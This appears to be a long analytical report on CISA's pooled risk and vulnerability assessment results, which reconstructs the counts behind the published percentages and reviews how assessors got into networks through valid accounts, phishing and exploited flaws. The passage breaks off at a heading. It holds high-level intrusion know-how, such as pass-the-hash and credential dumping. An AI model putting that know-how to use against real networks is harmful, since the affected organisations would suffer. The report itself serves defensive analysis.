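# CISA's risk and vulnerability assessments: what their pooled results show about breaking into networks and stealing AI model weights

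## What CISA's assessments are and what the agency publishes

A risk and vulnerability assessment (RVA) is a two-week penetration test, meaning an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's network, followed by a report on what worked and how to fix it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the US Coast Guard run these tests. CISA also published pooled results for fiscal years 2019 to 2023, which list the attack techniques that succeeded most often. These results are relevant to the theft of AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are stored in files on an organisation's network, and an intruder who copies the files has the core of the model. CISA did not design the assessments to test for this kind of theft, so it isn't obvious how far the results apply.

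Congress created CISA within the Department of Homeland Security in 2018. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) describes it as the federal government's lead civilian cybersecurity agency. Its work includes protecting federal networks, coordinating responses to incidents and securing critical infrastructure, the US government's term for 16 sectors such as healthcare and transport.

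### Who gets an assessment

CISA tests federal civilian agencies, high-priority operators of critical infrastructure (public and private), and selected state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to its analysis of the fiscal year 2023 assessments (CISA, 2024). The Coast Guard tests maritime infrastructure that state and local bodies or private firms operate.

The service is free, but organisations have to request it. Gabriel Davis, a risk operations lead at CISA, said in The Record's 2023 news report *CISA* that the agency lacked the manpower to meet every request. It chose among them based on its director's priorities and the threats it was seeing at the time, and it brought in the Coast Guard partly to reach more organisations. So the data cover organisations that volunteered and that CISA then picked.

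Assessments are confidential, but their data can be anonymised and pooled. An older fact sheet, *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment*, sets out the terms used by NCATS, the Homeland Security team that offered the service at the time. NCATS shared nothing that could identify an organisation without its written consent, but used anonymised data in reports on trends. It carried out assessments to find weaknesses before an attacker did, not in response to incidents.

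### One assessment from request to report

*Risk and Vulnerability Assessment* (2022), CISA's own description of the service, divides the work into four phases. First, the organisation requests the service, receives a briefing and signs the documents. Next, the two sides confirm the dates, agree which tests to run on which systems, and choose trusted points of contact inside the organisation. CISA then spends one week on external testing, from the internet, and one week on internal testing, from inside the network. Afterwards, it briefs the organisation on its first findings, delivers a final report within ten days and follows up on the repairs. An older NCATS sheet gives the same two weeks for testing and allows 180 days for the follow-up.

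The available tests cover networks, web applications, wireless access, email phishing and "war dialling", which means calling an organisation's telephone numbers to find modems that answer. CISA also reviews the settings of operating systems and databases against industry standards. Each organisation chooses from these during planning, so the pooled assessments did not all test the same things.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* is a full account of one RVA, which the agency carried out in January 2023 at a large healthcare organisation. In the first week, the assessors probed the organisation's internet-facing systems and found nothing significant to exploit, then sent phishing emails with malicious files. To be useful to an intruder, such a file must run on the victim's machine and open a command-and-control channel, a connection to the intruder's server through which the intruder can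 send instructions. Antivirus software and other protections stopped most of the files, and none of the rest connected.

The team next tried a fake login page, where twelve staff members entered their usernames and passwords. These did not help the team because the organisation had few systems that anyone could log in to from outside, and its cloud accounts required a second proof of identity. CISA added that its procedures at the time excluded certain attacks that could have bypassed this second check. A real intruder would not have had that limit, which weakens the failed phishing test as evidence that the organisation was safe.

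Many organisations that run Microsoft Windows keep a central directory, Active Directory, which records their users and machines and controls who can log in to which machines. The users and machines under one directory form a domain, and the servers that hold the directory are called domain controllers. A domain administrator has full rights over the whole domain. Someone who takes over such an account can create new accounts, reset passwords and log in to most machines in the domain, so CISA's assessors treat domain-level control as the goal of the second, internal week.

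A well-run system stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a string of characters computed from the password by a method nobody can run backwards. An intruder who copies a hash can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match, which is quick if the password is short or common. Some Windows login procedures accept the hash in place of the password, so the intruder doesn't need to guess. CISA (2021), in its analysis of fiscal year 2020, lists this technique, called "pass the hash", among the ways its teams moved from one machine to the next.

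At the healthcare organisation, the team began the internal week with a connection to the network but no account on it. Using ordinary weaknesses, it reached domain-level control by four separate routes and sensitive information by a fifth. Staff and service accounts had passwords that the team could guess or crack (the minimum length was eight characters), a printer still had its factory password, and the service that issues digital certificates had settings that let ordinary users obtain an administrator's identity. Old network services were still running, and one server lacked the fix for a well-known flaw. Tests of the databases and the wireless network found nothing significant. CISA rated four of the findings behind the takeover high severity and one medium.

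So the same organisation kept the assessors out for a week and lost control of its domain the next. The internal week goes ahead regardless of the external week's result, because the organisation gives the team access to its network. The pooled results on techniques that worked inside networks therefore don't show how often an outsider would have got in.

Assessors also hold back in ways that criminals do not. They look for the easiest way in that will not disrupt the organisation's operations, according to CISA's 2023 analysis, and they avoid malware where they can.

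### Scans, remote tests and red teams

An RVA is one of several CISA services that are easily confused. The lightest is vulnerability scanning, in which CISA's software continuously checks an organisation's internet-facing systems for known flaws without trying to exploit them. The NCATS version of the service rescanned a system after 12 hours if it had a critical flaw, and after seven days if the scan had found no flaws. Scanning lists the weaknesses visible from outside, while an RVA team tries to exploit weaknesses and combine them to see what an attacker could reach.

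Scanning is automatic, so it also starts quickly, typically within 72 hours of the paperwork, according to CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services*. Human testers are scarcer, and *Cybersecurity Assessments Summary*, a comparison of the agency's services, lists a wait of 9 to 15 months for the service with two weeks of testing, a description that fits the RVA.

The remote penetration test falls between the two, since people rather than software do the testing, but only from outside. NCATS offered it to reach more organisations, though it gave a narrower view of each. A separate phishing campaign runs for six weeks with emails of rising difficulty and measures how many staff click.

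A red team assessment takes much longer than an RVA. NCATS set aside 90 days for the former and ten for the latter. The team imitates an "advanced persistent threat" (APT), a capable intruder who stays in a network for a long time, often on behalf of a state. Once it has established a lasting presence, the team sets off a series of events meant to provoke a reaction and measures what the defenders do. An RVA mainly identifies weaknesses, while a red team assessment also tests whether anyone notices when they are exploited. The two overlap somewhat, since CISA's analyses for 2020 and 2021 include an evaluation of detection and response among the things an RVA may contain. But an RVA lasts only two weeks, including an agreed week inside the network, so the testers have little time to work as slowly as a stealthy intruder could.

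### ATT&CK and the yearly analyses

CISA needs a common vocabulary to pool results from hundreds of networks, and it uses MITRE ATT&CK. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains this public catalogue of how intruders behave, which is based on observations of real attacks. Its two main levels are tactics and techniques. A tactic is a goal, such as initial access (getting into a network from outside) or exfiltration (moving data out of it). A technique is a way of reaching that goal. Phishing and the use of valid accounts are both techniques for initial access. Using valid accounts means logging in with real credentials that the intruder has stolen, guessed or found still at their factory settings.

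The 2023 assessments map to 11 of the 14 tactics in the version of ATT&CK that CISA used. The other three are reconnaissance, the preparation of attack tools and infrastructure, and the deliberate damaging of systems or data. One technique can appear under several tactics. For example, in its analysis for fiscal year 2021, CISA (2022) reported valid accounts under initial access, persistence (keeping a foothold), privilege escalation (gaining greater rights) and defence evasion, with a different percentage for each.

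CISA publishes the results in an infographic and, from fiscal year 2020 on, an accompanying written report. The infographic lists the most successful techniques for each tactic with a percentage beside each, though it is not entirely clear what the percentages count. Security Magazine's *CISA releases FY2019 Risk Vulnerability Assessment Infographic* (2020) dates the first infographic to October 2020.

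| Fiscal year | Assessments | Published | Form | Real intruders used as examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44 | October 2020 | Infographic only | n/a |
| 2020 | 37 | July 2021 | Report and infographic | APT39 (Iran) |
| 2021 | 112 | May 2022 | Report and infographic | APT28 (Russia) |
| 2022 | 121, including the Coast Guard's | July 2023 | Report and infographic | APT41 (China) |
| 2023 | 143, including the Coast Guard's | September 2024 | Report and infographic | Several groups linked to China, among them Volt Typhoon |

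CISA's assessments total 457 over five years. The growth after 2021 is hard to interpret because the totals from 2022 on combine two agencies' figures. Masse (2023), in *CISA, USCG Publish Analysis Report on Findings*, a CISA staff notice, names Coast Guard Cyber Command as co-publisher for 2022 and gives only the joint figure. The mix of sectors is also uneven, and CISA warns against treating the numbers as rigorous statistics.

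Each written report is built around a sample attack path, an account of how a skilled intruder could get from the internet to an organisation's data through the weaknesses the assessors found. The first version had six steps: initial access, command and control, lateral movement (going from one machine or account to another), privilege escalation, data collection and exfiltration. The 2021 and 2023 reports have eleven. The intruder gets in, runs code to establish a foothold, makes it survive reboots, gains administrative rights and tries to avoid detection. The intruder then steals more credentials, surveys the network and moves through it towards the sensitive data. Finally, the intruder gathers the data, keeps a command-and-control channel open and sends the data out. For each step, CISA explains the tactic, gives the techniques that worked for its teams and how often they worked, describes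 how a real group did something similar, and lists remedies.

The path is a composite, not a record of a single break-in. CISA based it "loosely" on its teams' methods and how well each had worked, and said in the 2020 report that the path does not directly match what the teams did. It does not show how many of the assessments got from the first step to the last.

The general findings hardly change from year to year. CISA observed in its reports for 2020, 2021 and 2023, in nearly the same words, that most successful attacks used common methods such as phishing and default credentials, and that many organisations had the same weaknesses. In his interview with The Record, Davis took some comfort from this because it meant defenders knew where to put their effort.

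### Since the 2023 analysis

CISA does not appear to have published an analysis for fiscal year 2024 or 2025. In July 2025, it still listed the 2023 edition as the latest on *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments*, its web page for the series. In October 2025, it still described the report as annual on another page, *Cyber Assessments*, and named the same edition. Past editions came out roughly eight to twelve months after the fiscal year ended in September. At that pace, the 2024 edition was due by autumn 2025 and the 2025 edition by autumn 2026. The only evidence for 2026 is that nobody seems to have announced a new edition, and CISA may still publish late. For now, the newest test in the pooled data took place no later than September 2023.

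CISA has since shrunk, losing nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its workforce, in the first half of 2025, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. Bhakta adds that members of its red teams were among those who left. By January 2026 the agency had 2,389 people, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs*, and no full-year budget for fiscal 2026. The administration's request for 2027 would remove another 867 positions. MeriTalk, working from CISA's own budget documents, reports a budget cut of $386 million, while ITPro reports about $700 million, and the two figures do not reconcile. However, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that the acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire about 300 people.

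It is much less clear how the cuts affected the RVAs. The service was still open for bookings in July 2025, but there is no public count of the assessments CISA has completed since fiscal 2023. CISA could not keep up with requests even before the cuts, so it probably does fewer assessments now than it otherwise would. Several people told CyberScoop, for its article *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, that those who used to turn to CISA now look to consultants or industry alliances. In August 2026 five Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out which programmes the cuts had affected, and complained that little was known about it. In late October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that a new strategy gives the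 agency a year to review its capabilities.

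## What the published percentages count

CISA calls the percentages in its infographics success rates, but the series contains two different measures. The 2019 figures behave like rates per assessment, meaning the fraction of assessments in which a technique worked at least once. The later figures behave like shares of recorded successes, meaning the fraction of all logged successes under one tactic that used the technique. The two sets therefore don't form a single trend.

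Suppose assessors test ten networks and get into all of them using only valid accounts. The rate and the share for valid accounts are both 100%. The next year, they get into all ten with valid accounts again, and also into all ten by phishing. The rate for valid accounts is still 100%, but their share of the recorded successes drops to 50%, even though every network is as vulnerable to the technique as before.

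CISA does not publish the counts behind its percentages, so the counts that follow are reconstructions, made by looking for whole numbers that reproduce every percentage in a list, including the smallest. This works because a small total can produce only some percentages. For example, 20 of 44 assessments is 45.5%, but no whole number out of 44 gives 47%.

### Rates in 2019

*Most common MITRE ATT&CK tactics and techniques* (Belding, 2021) reports several figures from the 2019 edition. Emails with a malicious link gave initial access in 20 of the 44 assessments (45.5%). The other two figures it reports for initial access, 4.5% and 2.3%, correspond to two assessments and one. Elsewhere in the infographic, 68.2% is 30 assessments, 63.6% is 28 and 25% is 11.

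The figures for stealing credentials are better evidence. Belding gives 88% for credential dumping, which means copying stored passwords and hashes from a machine. He gives 68.2% for a kind of name spoofing, in which the testers' machine poses as a trusted source when a Windows computer looks up another machine, so that the computer sends it login data. The two add up to 156%. Shares of one total cannot exceed 100% together, but rates can, because both techniques may work in the same assessment. (The 88% is presumably 39 of 44, or 88.6%, without its decimal.)

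### Shares in 2021

The initial-access percentages in CISA's *FY21 RVA Results*, the infographic for 2021, cannot be shares of that year's 112 assessments. The infographic claims that valid accounts gave initial access in 51.5% of them, but 57 of 112 is 50.9% and 58 is 51.8%. None of the other figures in the initial-access list fits 112 either. The smallest is 0.7%, but a single assessment would be 0.9%. Some of the other lists go down to 0.3%, which would be about a third of an assessment.

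The eight initial-access figures also add up to exactly 100%, as shares of one total should. It is possible to find that total:

- If the smallest entry, 0.7%, stands for one success, the total lies between 134 and 153.
- Three entries stand at 1.5%, which must be two successes each. That rules out any total above 137.
- An entry at 5.1% fits as seven successes out of 136 or 137, but not out of 134 or 135.
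- No whole number out of 137 gives 36.0%, the figure for phishing links, while 49 out of 136 does.

So the total is 136 successes: 70 for valid accounts, and 49, 7, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 for the other seven techniques. A multiple such as 272 would give the same percentages, but every technique would then need an even number of successes, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

The other lists for 2021 give the same kind of result. CISA reports valid accounts at 72.0% under persistence, 47.4% under privilege escalation and 25.0% under defence evasion. The totals that fit these lists are 100, 152 and 288, which put the count for valid accounts at 72 in each. The percentages differ only because the assessors recorded more successes in total under privilege escalation than under persistence, and more still under defence evasion.

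Three other techniques with more than a handful of successes appear under both privilege escalation and defence evasion, and each also has the same count in both lists (30, 25 and 6). If the teams had logged each success under the goal it served at the time, some of these pairs would probably differ. It seems more likely that CISA kept one tally per technique and copied it to every tactic where ATT&CK lists that technique. The initial-access count for valid accounts is 70, nearly the same as the 72 elsewhere, so some of those 70 may be accounts that a team used only during its internal week. This is a guess, because CISA does not explain how it assigned successes to tactics, but it is a reason not to read the 2021 figure as a measure of how often outsiders got in.

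CISA's written report for 2021 adds to the confusion by describing its percentages in different ways. It says valid accounts were "responsible for 51 percent of successful attempts", which is the correct wording for a share. It then says phishing links succeeded "36 percent of the time" and reports name spoofing "in 20 percent of assessments". But that 20 percent is name spoofing's share of successes in stealing credentials, 61 of 306. If those 61 successes came from 61 different assessments, the technique worked in 54% of assessments, not 20%.

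### Shares again in 2023

CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results*, the 2023 infographic, gives percentages to two decimal places, which makes the reconstruction firmer. It lists twelve figures for initial access, from 41.28% for valid accounts and 26.30% for phishing links down to three entries at 0.31%. They add up to 100.01% because of rounding.

If 0.31% is one success, the total lies between 318 and 327. The entries at 0.92% must then be three successes each, which narrows the total to 325, 326 or 327. The entry at 2.75% is nine successes, which fits only 327. With that total, the twelve percentages convert to 135 successes for valid accounts, 86 for phishing links, and 31, 21, 20, 16, 9, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 for the rest. Only about one in thirty two-decimal percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 327, so twelve matches are very unlikely to be luck.

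The published percentages cannot be shares of the 143 assessments, because one assessment would be 0.70%, more than twice the 0.31% that appears three times. This is easy to miss from the headline figure alone, because the percentage for valid accounts is within 0.02 points of 59 out of 143 (41.26%).

### The years 2020 and 2022

The 2020 figures are shares as well. In its written report, CISA mostly describes them as percentages of successful attempts, though it also says that phishing links gave access "49 percent of the time". The arithmetic supports the first description. The report's four figures for initial access are 49% for phishing links, 9.8% for phishing attachments, and 11.8% each for valid accounts and for flaws in internet-facing applications. CISA conducted 37 assessments that year, and no whole number out of 37 gives 9.8% or 11.8%. The smallest total that fits all four figures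 is 51 successes, split 25, 5, 6 and 6. The remaining nine belong to techniques that the report leaves out, so readers can't check whether the full list adds up to 100%.

The 2020 figures for other tactics follow the same pattern. The lateral movement figures (29.8%, 25% and 11.9%) are consistent with shares of 84 successes, and the privilege escalation figures (37.5%, 21.9% and 15.6%) with shares of 32, which is fewer than the number of assessments. CISA therefore seems to have changed its measure between the first and second editions.

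Published coverage of the 2022 results gives only rounded figures. In CISA's report, as quoted by MeriTalk, valid accounts were "responsible for 54 percent of successful attempts", which describes a share of the total. The Record gives 33% for phishing links. Cybersecurity Dive gives 3% each for phishing attachments and external remote services, and 1% for flaws in public-facing applications.

These percentages are too coarse to show what total they were calculated from. They fit a total of 100 successes, 54 of them using valid accounts, and also a total of 220, with 119 using valid accounts. They also fit a total of 121, the number of assessments, so the arithmetic alone can't rule out that they are success rates per assessment. The case for reading the 2022 figures as shares of all successes therefore depends on CISA's wording and on the figures for the years before and after.

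### Why a falling share does not mean fewer break-ins

The reconstructed count sets an upper limit on the rate, although a share can't be converted into the rate itself. If valid accounts have 70 recorded successes in 112 assessments, they worked in at most 70 assessments, or 62.5%. The true rate is lower if some teams logged the technique more than once in the same assessment.

In general, the highest possible rate equals the share multiplied by the number of recorded successes per assessment. That number changed a great deal over the years, as the reconstruction for initial access shows.

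| Initial access (counts reconstructed) | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 37 | 112 | 143 |
| Recorded successes | 51 | 136 | 327 |
| Successes per assessment | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Valid accounts: published share | 11.8% | 51.5% | 41.28% |
| Valid accounts: count | 6 | 70 | 135 |
| Valid accounts: highest possible rate | 16% | 62.5% | 94% |
| Phishing links: published share | 49% | 36.0% | 26.30% |
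| Phishing links: count | 25 | 49 | 86 |
| Phishing links: highest possible rate | 68% | 44% | 60% |

Between 2021 and 2023, valid accounts' share of successes fell by ten points, while their highest possible rate rose from 62.5% to 94%. Phishing links' share also fell while their highest possible rate rose. Both shares fell because the teams logged nearly twice as many successes per assessment, spread over more techniques. CISA does not explain why the teams logged more successes. They may have found more ways into each network or just kept fuller records.

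The drop that drew the most attention was in valid accounts' share of the recorded ways in, from 54% in 2022 to 41% in 2023. It does not show that fewer networks were broken into through valid accounts. Because the 2022 figures are rounded, the highest possible rate that year could be either 45% (54 of 121 assessments) or 98% (119 of 121), which is below or above the 94% for 2023. Part of the drop in share comes from password cracking, which had 31 successes in the 2023 list but made up at most about 3% of the 2022 total. Without those 31, valid accounts would make up 46% of the 2023 total instead of 41%.

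Comparisons that begin in 2019 are worse because they switch from one measure to the other. The published figures for name spoofing were 68.2% in 2019, 19.9% in 2021 and 17% in 2022, but the 2021 figure allows a rate of up to 54%, so organisations may not have fixed the weakness as fully as the figures make it appear. The reconstruction implies a real fall of at least 14 points between the 2019 and 2021 groups of organisations, but far less than the 48 points between the published figures.

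The same problem affects comparisons within a single year, since each tactic has its own total. The next table shows the highest share in each 2023 list and the calculated count behind it. Three of the totals (privilege escalation, defence evasion and credential access) depend on correcting what seem to be misprints.

| Tactic, 2023 | Recorded successes (reconstructed) | Highest published share | Count (reconstructed) | Highest possible rate |
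|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 327 | 41.28% | 135 | 94% |
| Execution | 609 | 10.34% | 63 | 44% |
| Persistence | 263 | 42.21% | 111 | 78% |
| Privilege escalation | 226 | 44.69% | 101 | 71% |
| Defence evasion | 820 | 13.90% | 114 | 80% |
| Credential access | 693 | 15.01% | 104 | 73% |
| Discovery | 1,372 | 7.80% | 107 | 75% |
| Lateral movement | 290 | 26.55% | 77 | 54% |
| Collection | 208 | 41.83% | 87 | 61% |
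| Command and control | 392 | 18.88% | 74 | 52% |
| Exfiltration | 123 | 41.46% | 51 | 36% |

The leading technique for discovery, or surveying the network, succeeded 107 times, compared with 51 for the leading exfiltration technique. Its published share is only about a fifth as large (7.80% against 41.46%) because the teams used 22 different discovery techniques and recorded most of them often.

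The teams probably marked each technique once per assessment if it worked at all. No technique in the table has more successes than the 143 assessments, even under discovery, where the teams logged 1,372 successes in total. If they had counted every use, some techniques would probably have well over 143. If they did count each technique only once per assessment, the highest possible rates are the actual rates, and valid accounts gave initial access in about 94% of the 2023 assessments. CISA has not confirmed this counting method, so 94% is safer as an upper limit.

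Neither measure gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. CISA would have to publish how often each technique failed to show that, and the infographics list only successes. A technique that fails half the time can have a larger share than one that always works, if assessors try the first everywhere and the second rarely.

### Errors in the infographics

The infographics also contain plain mistakes. The 2023 edition lists 145 assessments, while CISA (2024) gives 143 in its announcement of the same results. The difference hardly matters to the analysis, since it would only lower the highest possible rate for valid accounts from 94% to 93%.

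The two pages of the 2021 infographic disagree with each other in several places:

- Under defence evasion, Mshta, a Windows program that testers used to run their own code, has 13.2% on one page and 13.4% on the other. Only 13.2% fits the total of 288 successes.
- Under collection, data from local systems has 28.7% on one page and 28.1% on the other. CISA's written report rounds it to 29%, which supports the higher figure.
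- Under execution, PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, comes first on one page and Mshta on the other, with the same two percentages. The written report puts Mshta first.
- Under command and control, two techniques swap places in the same way.

The 2023 edition has a more serious fault in its credential-access list. The chart groups the less common techniques as "Other", and a list beside it should name them. CISA seems to have pasted in the names from the persistence list, in the same order, so the list contains ways of keeping a foothold instead of ways of stealing passwords. The percentages beside the names do seem to belong to credential access, because they add up to 7.20%, which brings the whole list to 100%. The chart, however, gives "Other" as 9.51%. Readers can't tell which techniques these were, though they make up only 50 of the 693 recorded successes.

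Two more misprints appear in lists that don't add up. Under privilege escalation, one technique is listed at 5.34%, which is not a whole number of successes out of 226. Someone probably swapped the digits, since 3.54% would be eight successes and would make the list add up exactly. Under defence evasion, the chart includes a 7.3% that does not seem to belong to any technique, and the list adds up to 100% without it.

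Technique codes are unreliable too. ATT&CK gives each technique a code so that people can match it across reports, but the 2023 infographic uses T1605 for two different execution techniques. It also lists phishing attachments as T0865, a code from MITRE's separate catalogue for industrial control systems, while CISA's 2020 report uses T1566.001. Names are therefore a more reliable way to match techniques across years.

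Some entries are listed under a tactic where they make little sense. The 2023 list for initial access includes process injection, which hides code inside a running program and so requires the intruder to have already reached the machine. The list for exfiltration includes pass the hash, a way of logging in. These entries account for one success each, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists closely before publication.

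The label "success rate" is far more misleading than these errors, none of which changes the leading figure under any tactic by more than a fraction of a percentage point.

### How the press read the figures

Many news reports read CISA's label literally. Dark Reading's *CISA Analysis Reveals Successful Attack Techniques of FY 2020* states that phishing links gave initial access in 49% of the assessments. In the reconstruction, phishing links succeeded 25 times in 37 assessments, so the rate could have been as high as 68%. In this case, the misreading may have understated the problem.

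The 54% figure for valid accounts in the 2022 results covers only successful attempts at initial access by CISA and Coast Guard teams in 121 assessments. Cybersecurity Dive attributed "54% of all attacks studied" to valid accounts and presented this as a finding about intrusions by real threat actors. The Record opened its article by claiming that valid accounts featured in more than half of all cyberattacks on government bodies and critical infrastructure, then explained further down that the figures came from tests.

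Cybersecurity Dive also combined valid accounts and phishing into "nearly 90%" of infiltrations. The two figures are shares of the recorded successes, so they can be added, and 54% plus 33% gives 87%. This does not mean that teams got into nearly 90% of the networks using these two techniques. Success rates per network can't be added this way, because a team can get into the same network both ways.

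A year later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that valid accounts were behind two in five successful intrusions into critical infrastructure. It called the decline since 2022 a "silver lining", though the figures don't support that reading. It also presented the result alongside the security firm Mandiant's figures on real incidents, as if both described criminal attacks.

MeriTalk reported the 2022 measure correctly because it kept CISA's phrase about successful attempts. Some coverage also got the sample wrong. The Record's *Stolen account info still chief risk for federal agencies* describes all 143 tests in 2023 as tests of federal civilian agencies, although the tests also covered other groups.

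## How assessors got into networks

CISA's teams got into networks mainly by logging in with valid accounts and by emailing phishing links to staff. These two techniques made up 61% to 88% of recorded initial-access successes in each year from 2020 to 2023. Phishing links were the most common technique in 2020, and valid accounts were the most common in every later year.

The table below shows all five years. The 2019 column gives rates per assessment and the others give shares of recorded successes, so the 2019 figures can't be compared with the rest. The 2020 figures come from CISA's written report, the 2021 and 2023 figures from its infographics, and the 2019 and 2022 figures from press coverage, including Cybersecurity Dive. A dash means no figure is available.

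| Technique | 2019 (rate per assessment) | 2020 (share) | 2021 (share) | 2022 (probably share) | 2023 (share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid accounts | – | 11.8% | 51.5% | 54% | 41.28% |
| Phishing links | 45.5% | 49% | 36.0% | 33% | 26.30% |
| Phishing attachments | – | 9.8% | 5.1% | 3% | 4.89% to 9.48% |
| Exploited public-facing applications | – | 11.8% | 2.2% | 1% | 4.89% to 9.48% |
| External remote services | – | – | 1.5% | 3% | 2.75% |
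| Trusted relationships | – | – | 1.5% | – | 0.92% |
| Physical media and devices | – | – | 0% | – | 0.6% |

Two of the 2023 cells are ranges because the text of CISA's infographic separates four shares (9.48%, 6.42%, 6.12% and 4.89%) from their labels. The four labels are password cracking, phishing attachments, exploited public-facing applications and a general entry for spear phishing (phishing aimed at chosen people). The largest share, equal to 31 successes, probably belongs to password cracking. It is uncertain which of the other three shares belongs to which label.

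The 2023 list gives valid accounts one line but splits phishing across three, which affects the ranking. The three phishing lines total between 122 and 138 successes, compared with 135 for valid accounts, so phishing was about as common a way in.

Valid accounts attracted little attention at first. In 2020 they tied with flaws in public-facing applications as the second most common way assessors got in, but Dark Reading left them out of its list of that year's entry methods.

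### Valid accounts

A team with a valid username and password can log in as a member of staff would. Logging in requires no malware, so antivirus software has nothing to detect. The weakness is in how the organisation or its suppliers manage passwords and accounts, and CISA's reports describe several versions of it.

In 2020, CISA attributed many of these cases to insecure software development. Developers had written passwords into the code of web applications, or had accidentally published account details on forums and in public code repositories. Well-known applications also still used their default credentials. Manufacturers often ship every copy of a product with the same password and print it in the manual, so anyone can look it up.

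The 2021 report adds the accounts of former employees that nobody had removed from the central directory. These accounts are useful to an intruder because their owners are no longer there to notice a strange login. In 2023, CISA also mentioned weak passwords, which an intruder can find by repeated guessing. In both years, it noted that the accounts could often install or run unpatched or outdated software, so a login could lead directly to control of a machine.

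To address these weaknesses, CISA advises organisations to change default passwords, remove unneeded accounts, keep passwords out of code and require strong, unique ones. Its 2021 report recommends locking accounts after repeated failed logins and allowing administrator accounts to work only at set times. The 2023 report adds that administrators should have a separate account for ordinary work, and that failed logins should alert the security team.

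Some of these measures hardly need a trial, because nobody can log in with a deleted account or a default password that has been changed. It is harder to know whether an organisation has found every account that needs deleting or a new password, which the yearly analyses don't measure. Valid accounts were still the most common way in after 2021, but this doesn't show that the advice failed, because CISA doesn't say how many organisations it tested twice.

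### Phishing links and attachments

A phishing email can carry a link or attachment that delivers malware, which opens a connection back to the intruder, or it can link to a fake login page that collects a password. The malware has to get past the filters at the edge of the network, then past the antivirus and similar protections on the recipient's machine (the host), and the recipient usually has to open it. With a fake page, the email only has to arrive and the recipient has to enter the password. The intruder can then use the password if some system accepts it from outside without a further check.

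Emailed links succeeded far more often than attachments, with reconstructed counts of 25 against 5 in 2020 and 49 against 7 in 2021. This may be because mail filters can inspect an attached file directly, whereas a link leads to content outside the email. But the teams may also have sent more links, and CISA doesn't publish the number of attempts.

The series does contain one measurement of how well technical defences work against these emails. In the 2022 assessments, protections at the network border blocked 13% of phishing attempts and protections on the host blocked 78%. It is not obvious whether the second figure is a percentage of all attempts or only of those that passed the border. CISA's 2023 report says that host protection stops attempts "as they pass through network perimeter protection", which favours the latter. On that reading, of 100 attempts:

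- the border stops 13 and lets 87 through;
- the host stops 78% of those 87, or about 68;
- about 19 get past both.

If the 78% refers to all attempts, only 9 get past both. Either way, the host blocks most attempts, and an organisation that relies on its mail gateway alone would let through nearly nine in ten.

An intruder needs only one email to work, so even 9 in 100 getting through may be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten people who receive a surviving email opens it, and that each email succeeds or fails independently. If 19 in 100 emails survive, each email sent has about a 2% chance of working, and a campaign of 100 emails has about an 85% chance of at least one success. If 9 in 100 survive, the campaign's chance is about 60%. In practice, a team may send the same file to everyone, and a filter that recognises it once will usually recognise it every time. Campaigns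 are therefore more likely to fail completely than in this example, as the malicious files did at the healthcare organisation that CISA tested in January 2023.

In eight out of ten organisations, at least one person fell for an email from a CISA team, according to the phishing infographic that CISA's 2023 report cites. The infographic also states that 84% of employees took the bait within ten minutes of receiving the email. This presumably means 84% of those who took it at all, because by the infographic's own count only one in ten emails led someone to open a malicious attachment or interact with a malicious link. If so, there is very little time for a colleague's warning to prevent the first click, although a quick report could still help defenders contain the damage.

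Phishing someone successfully does not always give the assessment team access. At the healthcare organisation, twelve people gave away their passwords, but the team could not use them to get in. The figure of eight in ten is therefore best read as a measure of how often the human defence fails, before any technical defences are tested.

CISA recommends Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), which let the receiving server check whether an email came from the domain it names and whether anyone altered it on the way. They work against forged senders, but an intruder who registers a similar-looking domain can pass both checks. To guard against malware, CISA advised organisations in 2020 to disable macros (small programs inside office documents), allow only approved applications to run, and open attachments in an isolated environment before delivery.

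CISA's yearly analyses all recommend training, and by 2023 this included teaching staff how to report a suspicious email. None of them compares trained with untrained organisations. The 78% figure for host protections is much better evidence, although it covers several products at once and doesn't separate their effects.

### Flaws in internet-facing systems and the rarer routes

A public-facing application is any software that outsiders can reach from the internet, such as a website, a database or a file-transfer service. The intruder exploits a programming error in it. Most of the errors that CISA's teams exploited were publicly known, according to CISA's 2020 report, and working attack code for them may already have been circulating. In those cases, the underlying weakness is slow patching or a service that never had to be on the internet.

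This route was fairly rare in the assessments. The reconstructed counts give a rate of at most 16% of assessments in 2020 and under 3% in 2021. The 2023 rate is between 11% and 22%, depending on which of the four unlabelled shares belongs to this route. The low figures could mean that the organisations patched well. CISA's free scanning service looks for known flaws of this kind, though the analyses don't give the number of tested organisations that used it. The teams may also have had less reason to attack a server when an email would get them in.

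For this route, CISA recommends patching from a complete inventory of systems and software versions, so that forgotten servers don't go unpatched. It also recommends switching off unneeded services and giving outside researchers a way to report flaws. The success counts don't directly test these measures.

External remote services, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), let staff connect to the internal network from elsewhere. An intruder often needs a valid account to use one, so a single break-in may appear under both "valid accounts" and "external remote services". The published share of 1.5% to 3% may therefore understate how often teams got in through these services.

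A trusted relationship is access that an organisation gives to a supplier or partner, which an intruder can use after breaking into that supplier or partner. The assessors recorded two successes with this technique in 2021 and three in 2023. These low counts are weak evidence of how exposed the organisations were through their suppliers, because an RVA covers systems that the organisation has agreed to let the team test, which would normally leave out a supplier's own network.

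The same caution applies to physical media, because the standard tests don't include leaving infected USB sticks around or entering buildings. In 2023, the teams had one success with a device plugged into the organisation's equipment and one with removable media such as a USB stick. They had none in 2021. CISA's 2020 and 2021 reports both noted that real intruders have got in through planted media and with help from insiders, two routes the assessments hardly test.

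### Multifactor authentication

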